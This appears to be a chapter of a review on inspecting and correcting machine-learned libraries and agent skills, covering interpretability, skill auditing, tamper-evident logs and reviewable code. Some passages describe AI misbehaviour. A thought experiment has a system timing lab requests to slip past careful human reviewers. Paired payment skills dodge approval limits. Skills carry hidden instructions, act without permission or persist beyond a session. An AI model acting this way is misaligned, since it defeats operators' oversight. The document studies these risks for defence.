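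An imprecise description of one component can also mislead people reading components built several layers above it. Suppose the function that finds the *n*th largest number for DreamCoder's sorting program counted equal numbers as one. Its name would be accurate for the list 7, 5, 2, but for 7, 7, 2 it would return 2 as the second largest. The sorting program would then lose a 7, even though its own definition would look correct.

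### Missing purposes and unfamiliar concepts

Many learned components lack an explanation because the system discarded the information needed to give one. For example, Mitchell's robot left the goal out of each rule, even though its planner had just worked out that goal. Recording a component's purpose when the system creates the component would often take little extra work, while reconstructing the purpose later can be slow or impossible.

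Other components, even ones with short descriptions, are hard to understand because they correspond to no concept the reader has. For example, most people need training to understand a *ring* in algebra, which has a brief definition, yet they reason easily about complicated social situations. A better measure of simplicity than description length alone would be the length of a description that uses only concepts the reader already knows.

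People and programs may also choose different pieces to save. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* describes two experiments with 30 people each. Participants built patterns on a 10-by-10 grid by combining six basic shapes with seven operations, such as adding two patterns or reflecting one. They could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" to reuse. In the first experiment, each of the 14 patterns extended an earlier one, so it made sense to save finished patterns. In the second, 16 patterns came in groups of four, and each group shared a hidden piece that was more useful than any finished pattern.

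The researchers compared people's helpers with those of GPT-5.2 and of a program that compressed past solutions much as DreamCoder does. They scored each set of helpers by how much it shortened the solutions to all the patterns, including ones still to come. In the first experiment, both people and the compression program came close to the best possible score. In the second, people still came close, but the program did worse. GPT-5.2 scored lower than people in both experiments, even when its prompt included all the earlier tasks and solutions.

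The researchers conclude that people save helpers they expect to need, whereas the program saves helpers that would have been useful on earlier tasks. They inferred this from the scores, without building a model that predicts future tasks. They tested only one kind of puzzle, and they pooled the participants' most common helpers, which removes individual mistakes and probably makes people look better compared with the single compression program. Nobody in the experiments had to understand a machine's helpers, but the results suggest that when tasks change over time, a person who opens a machine-made library may not find the helpers they would have made themselves.

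### Context and combination

An explanation can be accurate in one setting and wrong in another. A programmer setting up a project on Google's cloud service received error 403, which conventionally means that the user lacks permission. The programmer spent time changing the login method before discovering that the service also returned 403 when a project did not exist. Agents' skills depend on context even more, since the same spreadsheet skill raised one model's score and lowered another's.

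Components can also have effects together that none has alone. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for payments above $10,000. Its agent has one skill that splits an order if the supplier's form rejects it as too large, and another that pays each order as soon as it is ready. Together they can turn a $15,000 purchase into two $7,500 payments that don't need a manager's approval. A reviewer who read each skill separately could reasonably accept both. Reviewing every combination soon becomes impractical. The 235 skills that Memento-Skills built form 27,495 pairs and more than two million groups of three.

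In a thought experiment about deception in AI systems, developers have trained a system to block any reasoning that leads towards deceiving its operators. The system sends batches of instructions to a biology laboratory and finds that long batches take much longer to start. The delay occurs because people review them, but the system cannot consider this because its training blocks thoughts about the review.

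Another process in the system detects that work has stalled. It translates the situation into an abstract network of points and connections and searches for a route to the goal, a method that has worked on many other problems. Some of the points stand for operators, and the weights on their connections reflect how carefully each one checks the system's work. The resulting plan is to send about a dozen small requests first, then submit the long one on a particular weekday. This plan avoids careful review, although no step in finding it involved a thought that the training would classify as deceptive.

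Developers could not remove the methods involved, because the system needs them for harmless work such as planning routes through a computer network. Deceiving the people running it would help the system reach its goal, and a capable problem solver could discover this in many ways. On this view, training each part not to deceive does not ensure that the parts won't deceive when combined. Developers would have to make deception useless to the system, or understand how it combines its methods well enough to notice when a combination becomes deceptive.

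The author concedes that the story's details are improbable. A researcher who read a draft questioned why a blocked system would find such an elaborate workaround instead of a more ordinary one. The researcher also thought most developers hoped to train systems to report their reasoning honestly, rather than just to penalise deception. The author replied that training for honest reports could fail in a similar way as systems become more capable. The story describes a possible mechanism but gives no evidence of how often it would occur. The people running the system could also notice the pattern without inspecting its thoughts, for instance by comparing the timing of requests with the staff schedule.

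In simpler systems such as STRIPS, people can calculate what two macros will do in sequence from their add and delete lists, provided the lists are complete. The same calculation would work for the two payment skills only if their descriptions mentioned the approval rule, which the people who wrote them may not have known about.

### Readable learners with unreadable contents

People can understand every line of a learning program and still not understand what it learns. If the program reads a book, its later behaviour depends on what it took from the book, which its designers did not write. Designers who want it to learn concepts they lack themselves cannot put those concepts in by hand, so some kind of search has to find them.

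Soar's chunking procedure takes a few paragraphs to explain, but it can produce more than 100,000 rules. Neural networks are a more extreme case. The usual training method repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Anyone with the files can read the exact value of every parameter and still not know how the network does its task.

A readable learner is still valuable because it leaves people with one less unknown. It can also provide narrow guarantees about everything it learns, however large the library becomes. For example, the purpose of each of Korf's macros is clear from its place in the table, and once a proof assistant has accepted a lemma, people can rely on it without knowing how the system found it.

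### Skills inside a network's weights

People can open, edit or delete a skill stored in a SKILL.md file. Some developers instead train skills into a model's weights, which saves space in the context window. People then have no separate file to open, and changing a skill requires more training.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, studied a common way to train a skill into a model. The model first carries out tasks with the skill in its context. Developers then collect the records of its successful attempts, remove the skill from them, and train the same model on what remains. The method can work very well. On simulated household tasks, a small Qwen model initially succeeded 39 percent of the time without the skill and 68 percent with the skill in its context. After training, it succeeded 84 percent of the time without the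 skill.

However, the trained models often referred to a skill that was no longer available. For example, one model began its search for a lamp with "According to the skills". Across household tasks, online shopping and grid puzzles, between 12.2 and 46.0 percent of test records contained such a reference. The models had learned to do this from their training records, in which they had mentioned the skill while it was still available.

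Liu and colleagues told the model not to mention the skill while it produced the training records. On 1,000 household tasks, this raised the share of records that mentioned it from 38.9 to 51.9 percent, partly because the model now mentioned that instruction. Further training with reinforcement learning improved the models' success rates but left most of the references in place, since the reward depended only on completing the task.

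A more precise correction worked. The researchers trained a detector to find sentences that referred to the missing skill, then either rewrote those sentences or excluded them from training. Excluding them reduced the problem by 72.5 to 94.6 percent without a significant loss of success. On the shopping tasks, the smaller model's rate fell from 46.0 to 3.4 percent. Excluding random sentences had no such effect.

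Liu and colleagues point out that a false reference makes an agent harder to audit, because people use its stated reasons and sources to check its work. An auditor may look for a guide that the agent did not have. But the corrected models give an auditor less information. In the lamp example, they took the same action, and their only stated reason was that lamps are usually on desks or side tables. This is accurate about lamps, but it no longer gives any clue that a skill shaped the behaviour.

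### What individual neurons do

A network's weights may be easier to interpret than researchers had thought. A network contains many *neurons*, units that combine their inputs into a single number. Researchers had largely stopped trying to interpret neurons one at a time, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model reacted to both cat faces and car fronts. The leading explanation was that a network with more concepts than neurons has to use the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often trained a second model, such as a *sparse autoencoder*, to separate the concepts into clearer units called features.

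In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of the original evidence for the packing explanation. Because a neuron's output can be positive or negative, Cammarata counted the two directions separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of these directions had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

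Like the robot's rules, some neurons look arbitrary until someone traces how they developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then during training came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might conclude that it detected unrelated strings.

Other researchers reached compatible results by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that tracing a model's behaviour through neurons requires no more units than tracing it through sparse autoencoder features (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). In a project at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, 2026). One neuron adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking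 program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of this neuron, based on the inputs that activate it, did not mention "John". In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

Neurons may also help people find skills and other behaviour that developers have trained into a model's weights. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared fine-tuned models with the originals and found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had. Examining neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in the fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap also studied models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so deleting a skill from a model's weights might be difficult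 in the same way. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90 percent figure depends on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) notes more generally that a neuron may respond to a coherent set of inputs and still play several roles in the model's computation, so it can pass one test for having a single meaning and fail another.

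*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written descriptions of neurons could predict their behaviour. Given a description, a language model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is a fairly easy comparison, because most of it has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. The researchers also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) called for tests on unfamiliar patterns, nonsense and malicious prompts. Safety depends heavily on such cases, and a description based on ordinary text may not hold for them.

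Even if every neuron had a good description, a person would have a great many descriptions to read. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron outputs they studied in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 models and counted the neurons each one needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At ten words per neuron, describing those needed for a single token in the largest model would take nearly three million words. To use these descriptions, a person would have to group the neurons into larger parts that can themselves be described reliably, like the layers in the six-layer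 library.

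## How can people inspect and correct a learned library?

Even when a library stores its components as readable code or text, a person who opens a function labelled fn_42 still has to work out what it does, whether it works correctly, and what would break if it were removed.

### Names and descriptions

Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) argued in *LILO* that understanding DreamCoder's libraries takes expertise in both the subject and the lambda calculus, the notation its programs use. Their system, LILO, adds documentation to library learning. In each cycle, a language model and an ordinary search look for programs that solve the tasks. Stitch then finds functions that compress those programs, and the AutoDoc step gives each function a name and a description.

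AutoDoc has a language model name each learned function after showing it the function's code and some solved tasks that use it. In a set of text-editing tasks, a function called fn_42 matched any of the letters a, e, i, o and u, and the examples included instructions such as replacing each vowel with an "s". The model named the function vowel_regex ("regex" is short for regular expression, a pattern for matching text). AutoDoc works through the functions in order, so later names can build on earlier ones. When a later function contained "not vowel_regex", the model named it replace_consonant_with_substring.

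The names affected how well the language model could use the library. The table shows the average percentage of test tasks solved over three runs:

| Version | Editing text | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| With unnamed functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| With names and descriptions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Language model and ordinary search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
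| Full LILO | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

Unnamed functions made the model worse at all three kinds of task. In text editing, its average fell by 22.9 points. (The paper's text gives the drop as 30.6 points, which compares the best runs.) Documentation recovered less than half of the loss in text editing, most of the small loss on scenes and none of the loss on drawing. Full LILO had the highest averages, but its lead over the version with search and no library was clear only on drawing, where its results varied widely between runs.

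AutoDoc's clearest errors were also in the drawing library. The names it gave two polygon-drawing functions described moving and rotating in a loop, without mentioning polygons. It also said that one of these functions doubles a length that stays constant. Grand and colleagues explain that AutoDoc sometimes repeats a statement that was true of an earlier function but is false of the current one.

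A description can help a model even if it is inaccurate. LILO gives the model up to 16 attempts, runs the programs it writes, and keeps only those that solve the task. A misleading description might therefore cause a few failed attempts without affecting the final score, but a person who relies on the same description has no similar check to catch the mistake.

Even a good name may be accurate only for inputs like those in the examples. In LILO's text-editing library, a consonant is anything that vowel_regex does not match, which includes digits and hyphens. The name is accurate for ordinary lower-case words, but it would mislead someone who used the function on product codes. To catch such problems, one could give a second model only the description, have it write the function, and compare the two functions on many inputs, including unusual ones. This would probably expose the error about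 the doubled length, but it would not show whether the description gives the right reason for having the function.

### Contracts that results can contradict

*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes part of a skill's description testable. Each skill has a contract that states its purpose, procedure, observable conditions and version history. The conditions cover when the skill applies, which steps it requires, which actions it forbids and what should be true at the end. Skill-V checks these conditions against the agent's actions and observations. It ignores the agent's stated thoughts, so an agent can't meet a condition just by stating a plan.

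After each run, Skill-V compares the conditions with the result:

| | Task succeeded | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Run met the conditions** | Evidence for the contract | Conditions may be too loose |
| **Run broke the conditions** | Conditions may be too strict | Evidence for the contract |

In one simulated household task, the agent collected only one of the two objects it needed, yet the run met the conditions of a skill for keeping count. Skill-V therefore added a check that counts distinct objects. Another skill, for avoiding repeated searches, treated any two identical actions in a row as a loop. A successful run contained such a pair, so Skill-V changed the rule to require three.

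A language model proposes these revisions, but fixed code decides whether to accept them. A revision must leave the skill's protected statement of purpose unchanged. Skill-V also replays the revision against past runs, and rejects it if its conditions disagree with the results more often, or rule out more successful runs, than before. A revision that passes can still be poor. Even with the higher limit, the loop condition wrongly ruled out two-thirds of the successful runs in its replay.

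Skill-V completed 95.3 percent of the household tasks and 85.9 percent of the online shopping tasks. A competing system, Skill1, completed 97.5 percent of the household tasks but stored 5,000 skills, compared with about 200 for Skill-V. To separate the library's contribution from the model's, Ma and colleagues tested the same trained model with different libraries. It completed 78.6 percent of the household tasks with no skills, 89.0 percent with the original library and 95.3 percent with the final one.

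They also trained versions with parts of the system missing:

| Version | Household tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 95.3% |
| No language model to judge whether a skill applies | 89.1% |
| No replay of past runs before accepting a revision | 75.0% |
| Original library, never changed | 73.4% |
| Skills chosen only by similarity to the task | 71.9% |
| New skills, but no revisions | 68.8% |
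| New skills, and revisions based only on failures | 67.2% |

Adding skills without revising the old ones did not help. Without the replay test, Skill-V accepted 46 revisions instead of 10, and nine of the 46 made the conditions disagree with past results more often. These comparisons probably exaggerate the direct effect of the revisions, because part of the gap must come from differences in the models' training. The original library scored 73.4 percent here but 89.0 percent with the fully trained model.

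The replay test has a credit assignment problem, because a run succeeds or fails as a whole. A sound skill may look faulty if another skill ruined the run. New skills also guide the agent before they have any testable conditions, and Skill-V never deletes a skill, even one based on a bad strategy. If the environment changes, past runs may support the wrong behaviour. Unless someone adds a privacy condition, a run that buys the right product but also sends the customer's address to a stranger would count as evidence for the contract.

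### Trying out a skill before installing it

*From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) describes SkillAudit, a system that tests published skills. A language model writes three tasks based on the skill's instructions. An agent then does each task twice, once with the skill and once without. Both runs take place in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that logs the agent's actions, file changes and network traffic. Each task states only the goal, so the agent doesn't get the skill's advice in the run without it. A language model scores both runs against the same checklist.

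The researchers tested 226 highly ranked skills. With GPT-5.4, the skills raised the average share of checklist items the agent met from 76.3 to 94.6 percent, but made the agent slightly slower on average. SkillAudit's tasks target what the skill offers and the unaided agent lacks, so this gain is probably larger than a typical user would see. The gains also tended to be smaller for agents that already did well without skills, so a useful skill may become redundant after a model upgrade.

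To check a skill's safety, SkillAudit first has a language model scan the whole skill for 21 patterns, such as hidden instructions or attempts to read passwords. It then builds a task around each suspected risk to see whether an agent will act on it. In a trial on skills with 186 planted risks, the scanner found 169 and raised 50 false alarms. SkillAudit rated 17 of the 226 published skills (7.5 percent) as risky.

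Whether a risk led to harmful action depended heavily on the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused more often, acted on 23 percent of the suspected risks, compared with 37 percent for GPT-5.1 and 53 percent for GPT-5.4. A safety rating from one model may therefore be wrong for another, just as a skill that helps one model may hinder another.

SkillAudit's rating can be more reassuring than the evidence justifies. A skill starts with 100 points and loses at most 15 for each severe risk, but SkillAudit calls it risky only if the score falls below 80. A skill with one severe risk that an agent definitely acted on would score 85 and get the milder rating of "caution". If the scan finds nothing, SkillAudit skips the safety tests in the sandbox and awards all 100 points, so it could miss a danger outside the 21 patterns. It also tests skills one at a time, so the payment skills in the last section,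 which together avoid a manager's approval, could both pass.

### What students overlooked

People who review skills may also look in the wrong place. In *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026) describe an exercise in two cybersecurity courses at the University of Washington Tacoma. The 22 students examined three skills, each with a harmless script and a risk in its instructions or settings:

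- A skill for remembering assignment requirements added its reminders to its own SKILL.md, where the agent could treat them as instructions in later sessions.
- A skill for routine maintenance let the agent take related actions without asking for permission.
- A skill for tracking unfinished work kept the agent running after the session ended.

When students found nothing wrong with a script, they tended to conclude that the skill was safe. Of the eleven who answered surveys before and after the exercise, only one mentioned beforehand that they would read a skill's instructions.

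The students wrote down a recommendation for each skill, then ran a security scanner and reconsidered their recommendations. Ten of the 11 said the scanner added something to their own inspection. One had not realised that the setting "persistence: true" would keep the agent running in the background. Another said their own inspection supplied context the scanner couldn't catch.

Students could also recommend a change to a skill instead of accepting or rejecting it. For example, they could suggest that the assignment skill save its reminders in a separate file, which would make it much safer.

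After the exercise, all 11 students agreed that they could decide what should happen before someone installs a skill, up from six. This measures the students' confidence. Wen and colleagues did not collect the worksheets, so they can't tell whether the students' decisions improved. The scanner flagged only the one intended risk in each skill, so students got no practice with false alarms or missed risks.

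### Records of origin and use

Investigators also need records of what an agent did, because inspecting a skill in advance does not show which version the agent later used. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) say in *Auditable Agents* that these records should show what the agent did, what else was happening at the time, whether the agent followed the rules, and which person or component was responsible. The records should also make tampering detectable.

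In one example, an agent reads customer records and sends an email that discloses private information. A basic log lists the database query and the email but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version and that a person approved the second. Without those entries, an investigator can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or evaded the policy.

A rule can be impossible to check if the log lacks one type of entry. For example, if a payment requires approval but the log doesn't record approvals, even a complete list of payments won't show whether the agent complied.

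Each entry in a log can include a short code computed from the previous entry, so that changing one entry breaks the chain after it and makes the tampering detectable. A digital signature lets outsiders check the chain. Nian and colleagues report that their tool, which checks and records each action this way, adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The tool identifies the component that took an action, but it may not record everything that led to the action, such as which agent delegated the task.

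*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a record of an agent that people can review before deployment. Like a bill of materials, it lists the agent's parts, but it also covers what the agent may do. Its fields include the owner and version, each tool's source and permissions, what the agent remembers, which actions need approval and which events it logs. When a new version comes out, a program can compare its record with the previous one and list any new powers.

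In a test on 13 open-source agents, the program identified all 33 changes that the researchers had introduced. These were changes to the record itself, so the test does not show that the program would catch a permission nobody had declared. The agents' logging was weak. Even coding agents, which scored highest for how well an investigator could reconstruct events, averaged only 34.6 out of 100.

A skill that an agent writes for itself has no publisher to name as its source, so it also needs a record of the model that wrote it and the runs it came from. Nian and colleagues suggest that a skill should carry a signature, its version and its permissions, but they leave open what the minimum record should be. Keeping the original runs would also preserve evidence of the skill's purpose, which Mitchell's robot discarded when it stored a rule.

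### Removing a faulty component

Suppose an engineer discovers the fault from the last section, where the function for the *n*th largest number counts equal numbers only once and so spoils the sorting program. Deleting the function would leave the sorting program calling something that no longer exists. A safer correction has several steps:

1. **Find what depends on it.** In code, a tool can list the functions that call the faulty one, then the functions that call those. The engineer also needs to look for copies of the faulty code under other names.
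2. **Limit the damage.** The system stops offering the function for new programs but keeps its definition for existing ones, much as MACLEARN does with macros that it prunes. If the fault is dangerous, the engineer also disables the programs that use it.
3. **Add a corrected version under a new name.** Some programs may rely on the fault. For example, a program that finds the silver-medal score in a contest may work only because the function treats two equal gold-medal scores as one. Overwriting the function would repair the sorting program and break this one.
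4. **Move and retest the dependants.** The engineer switches them to the new version one at a time, starting with the lowest layer, and tests each on its old cases and on lists with equal numbers. The medal program should keep the old behaviour, under a name that describes it.
5. **Remove the old version and record the reason.** The record should prevent the system from learning the same faulty function again, as SELM's list of removed skills does. Logs of past use can also show which earlier results need correcting.

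The first step is harder with written skills. A skill may tell the agent to "rank the scores" without naming another skill, leaving the agent to choose one while it works. The engineer would need logs to find out which one it chose. Nian and colleagues point out that ordinary logs show what each step did but not what it relied on.

Shared components are easier to read but take more work to correct. In the last section's six-layer library, if every component called all three in the layer below, a fault in one bottom-layer component would affect 13 others. Without sharing, the fault would affect only five others, but the engineer would have 364 definitions to read instead of 16. The engineer might still have to make many more repairs if the unshared components contained copies of the same mistake.

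The system's design also determines whether an engineer can correct the library and whether the correction lasts. In OOPS, an engineer could not remove a frozen program. A system that can edit itself might restore a deleted component or weaken the tests that exposed it. The engineer's tests and list of removals therefore need to be protected from the system's edits, as Lenat protected a small part of EURISKO's code.

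### Proof without understanding

A proof can cover every possible input, which testing usually can't, but it establishes only the statement that someone chose to prove. Suppose a proof assistant confirms that a sorting program always returns numbers from largest to smallest. A program that turns 7, 7, 2 into 7, 2 could still pass. The engineer also needs to prove that the output contains every original number as many times as the input does. The proof assistant can check either statement, but a person has to notice that the second one is necessary.

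Someone may also have a correct proof of the right statement and still not know why it works. Theoretical computer scientists now face a similar problem with their own papers. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, a document about rule changes at one of the field's leading conferences, warns that AI tools let people write papers on important open problems without understanding them. Such authors may be unable to explain their results, answer questions or suggest what to study next.

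The committee also wanted to limit the number of submissions. The two previous conferences received about 800 each, while STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665 papers. STOC's *Call for Papers* limits each author to five submissions and requires every listed author to be human. Authors may use AI, but they must disclose any substantial use and submit a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to give the talk in person, and the talk should reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering its technical merits.

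The same distinction matters when an engineer has to change a program. A proof that the program sorts numbers correctly is little help in adapting it to sort surnames. Whoever approves a component could take a test like STOC's, predicting what the component will do with unfamiliar inputs and explaining why. A fluent explanation on its own is weaker evidence of understanding, because the person may have got it from the model that wrote the component.

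### Building AI from code that people can review

A more ambitious proposal, constructability, would avoid most opaque components from the start. Language models would write an AI system as ordinary code and improve it through *pull requests*, proposed edits that people and other models review and test before accepting. The system could include small neural networks for narrow tasks. Voyager is similar, but under this proposal people would check the whole program before release, remove dangerous skills and prevent it from learning new ones afterwards. This would be design in the last section's sense, with models doing most of the designing.

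Supporters of the proposal point to the chess program Stockfish. Before it adopted a neural network in 2020, it gained more than 700 points on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, while its code stayed about the same length. This shows that programmers can greatly improve a readable system without making it much longer, at least for a game with exact rules.

It is less clear whether this would work for tasks such as recognising images or holding a conversation. The supporters built a prototype that recognises one kind of flower by combining small networks that detect its parts, such as petals. It was right 76 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for an ordinary small network and 50 percent for guessing.

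Reviewing the code would also take a great deal of work. The supporters compare a possible system to macOS, which they estimate has 100 million lines of code. They also admire the database program SQLite, which has 590 lines of tests for every line of code. At that ratio, a system the size of macOS would need 59 billion lines of tests. Models could write and review most of this code, but people would then have to trust opaque models to check a system that is supposed to be transparent.

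Malicious code can also look innocent. Programmers in the Underhanded C Contest compete to write readable code that secretly misbehaves, often through what looks like an honest mistake. Reviewers would have to catch essentially every bug to rule out this kind of sabotage. Strict coding rules, such as a fixed limit on how many times each loop can run, would make bugs easier to catch but restrict what the programs could do.

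The proposal also depends on companies not deploying the powerful models that write the code. A company that already has such a model could use it directly, without paying for the review or accepting a less capable system. The supporters think preventing this would require an international agreement, which they admit would be unstable.
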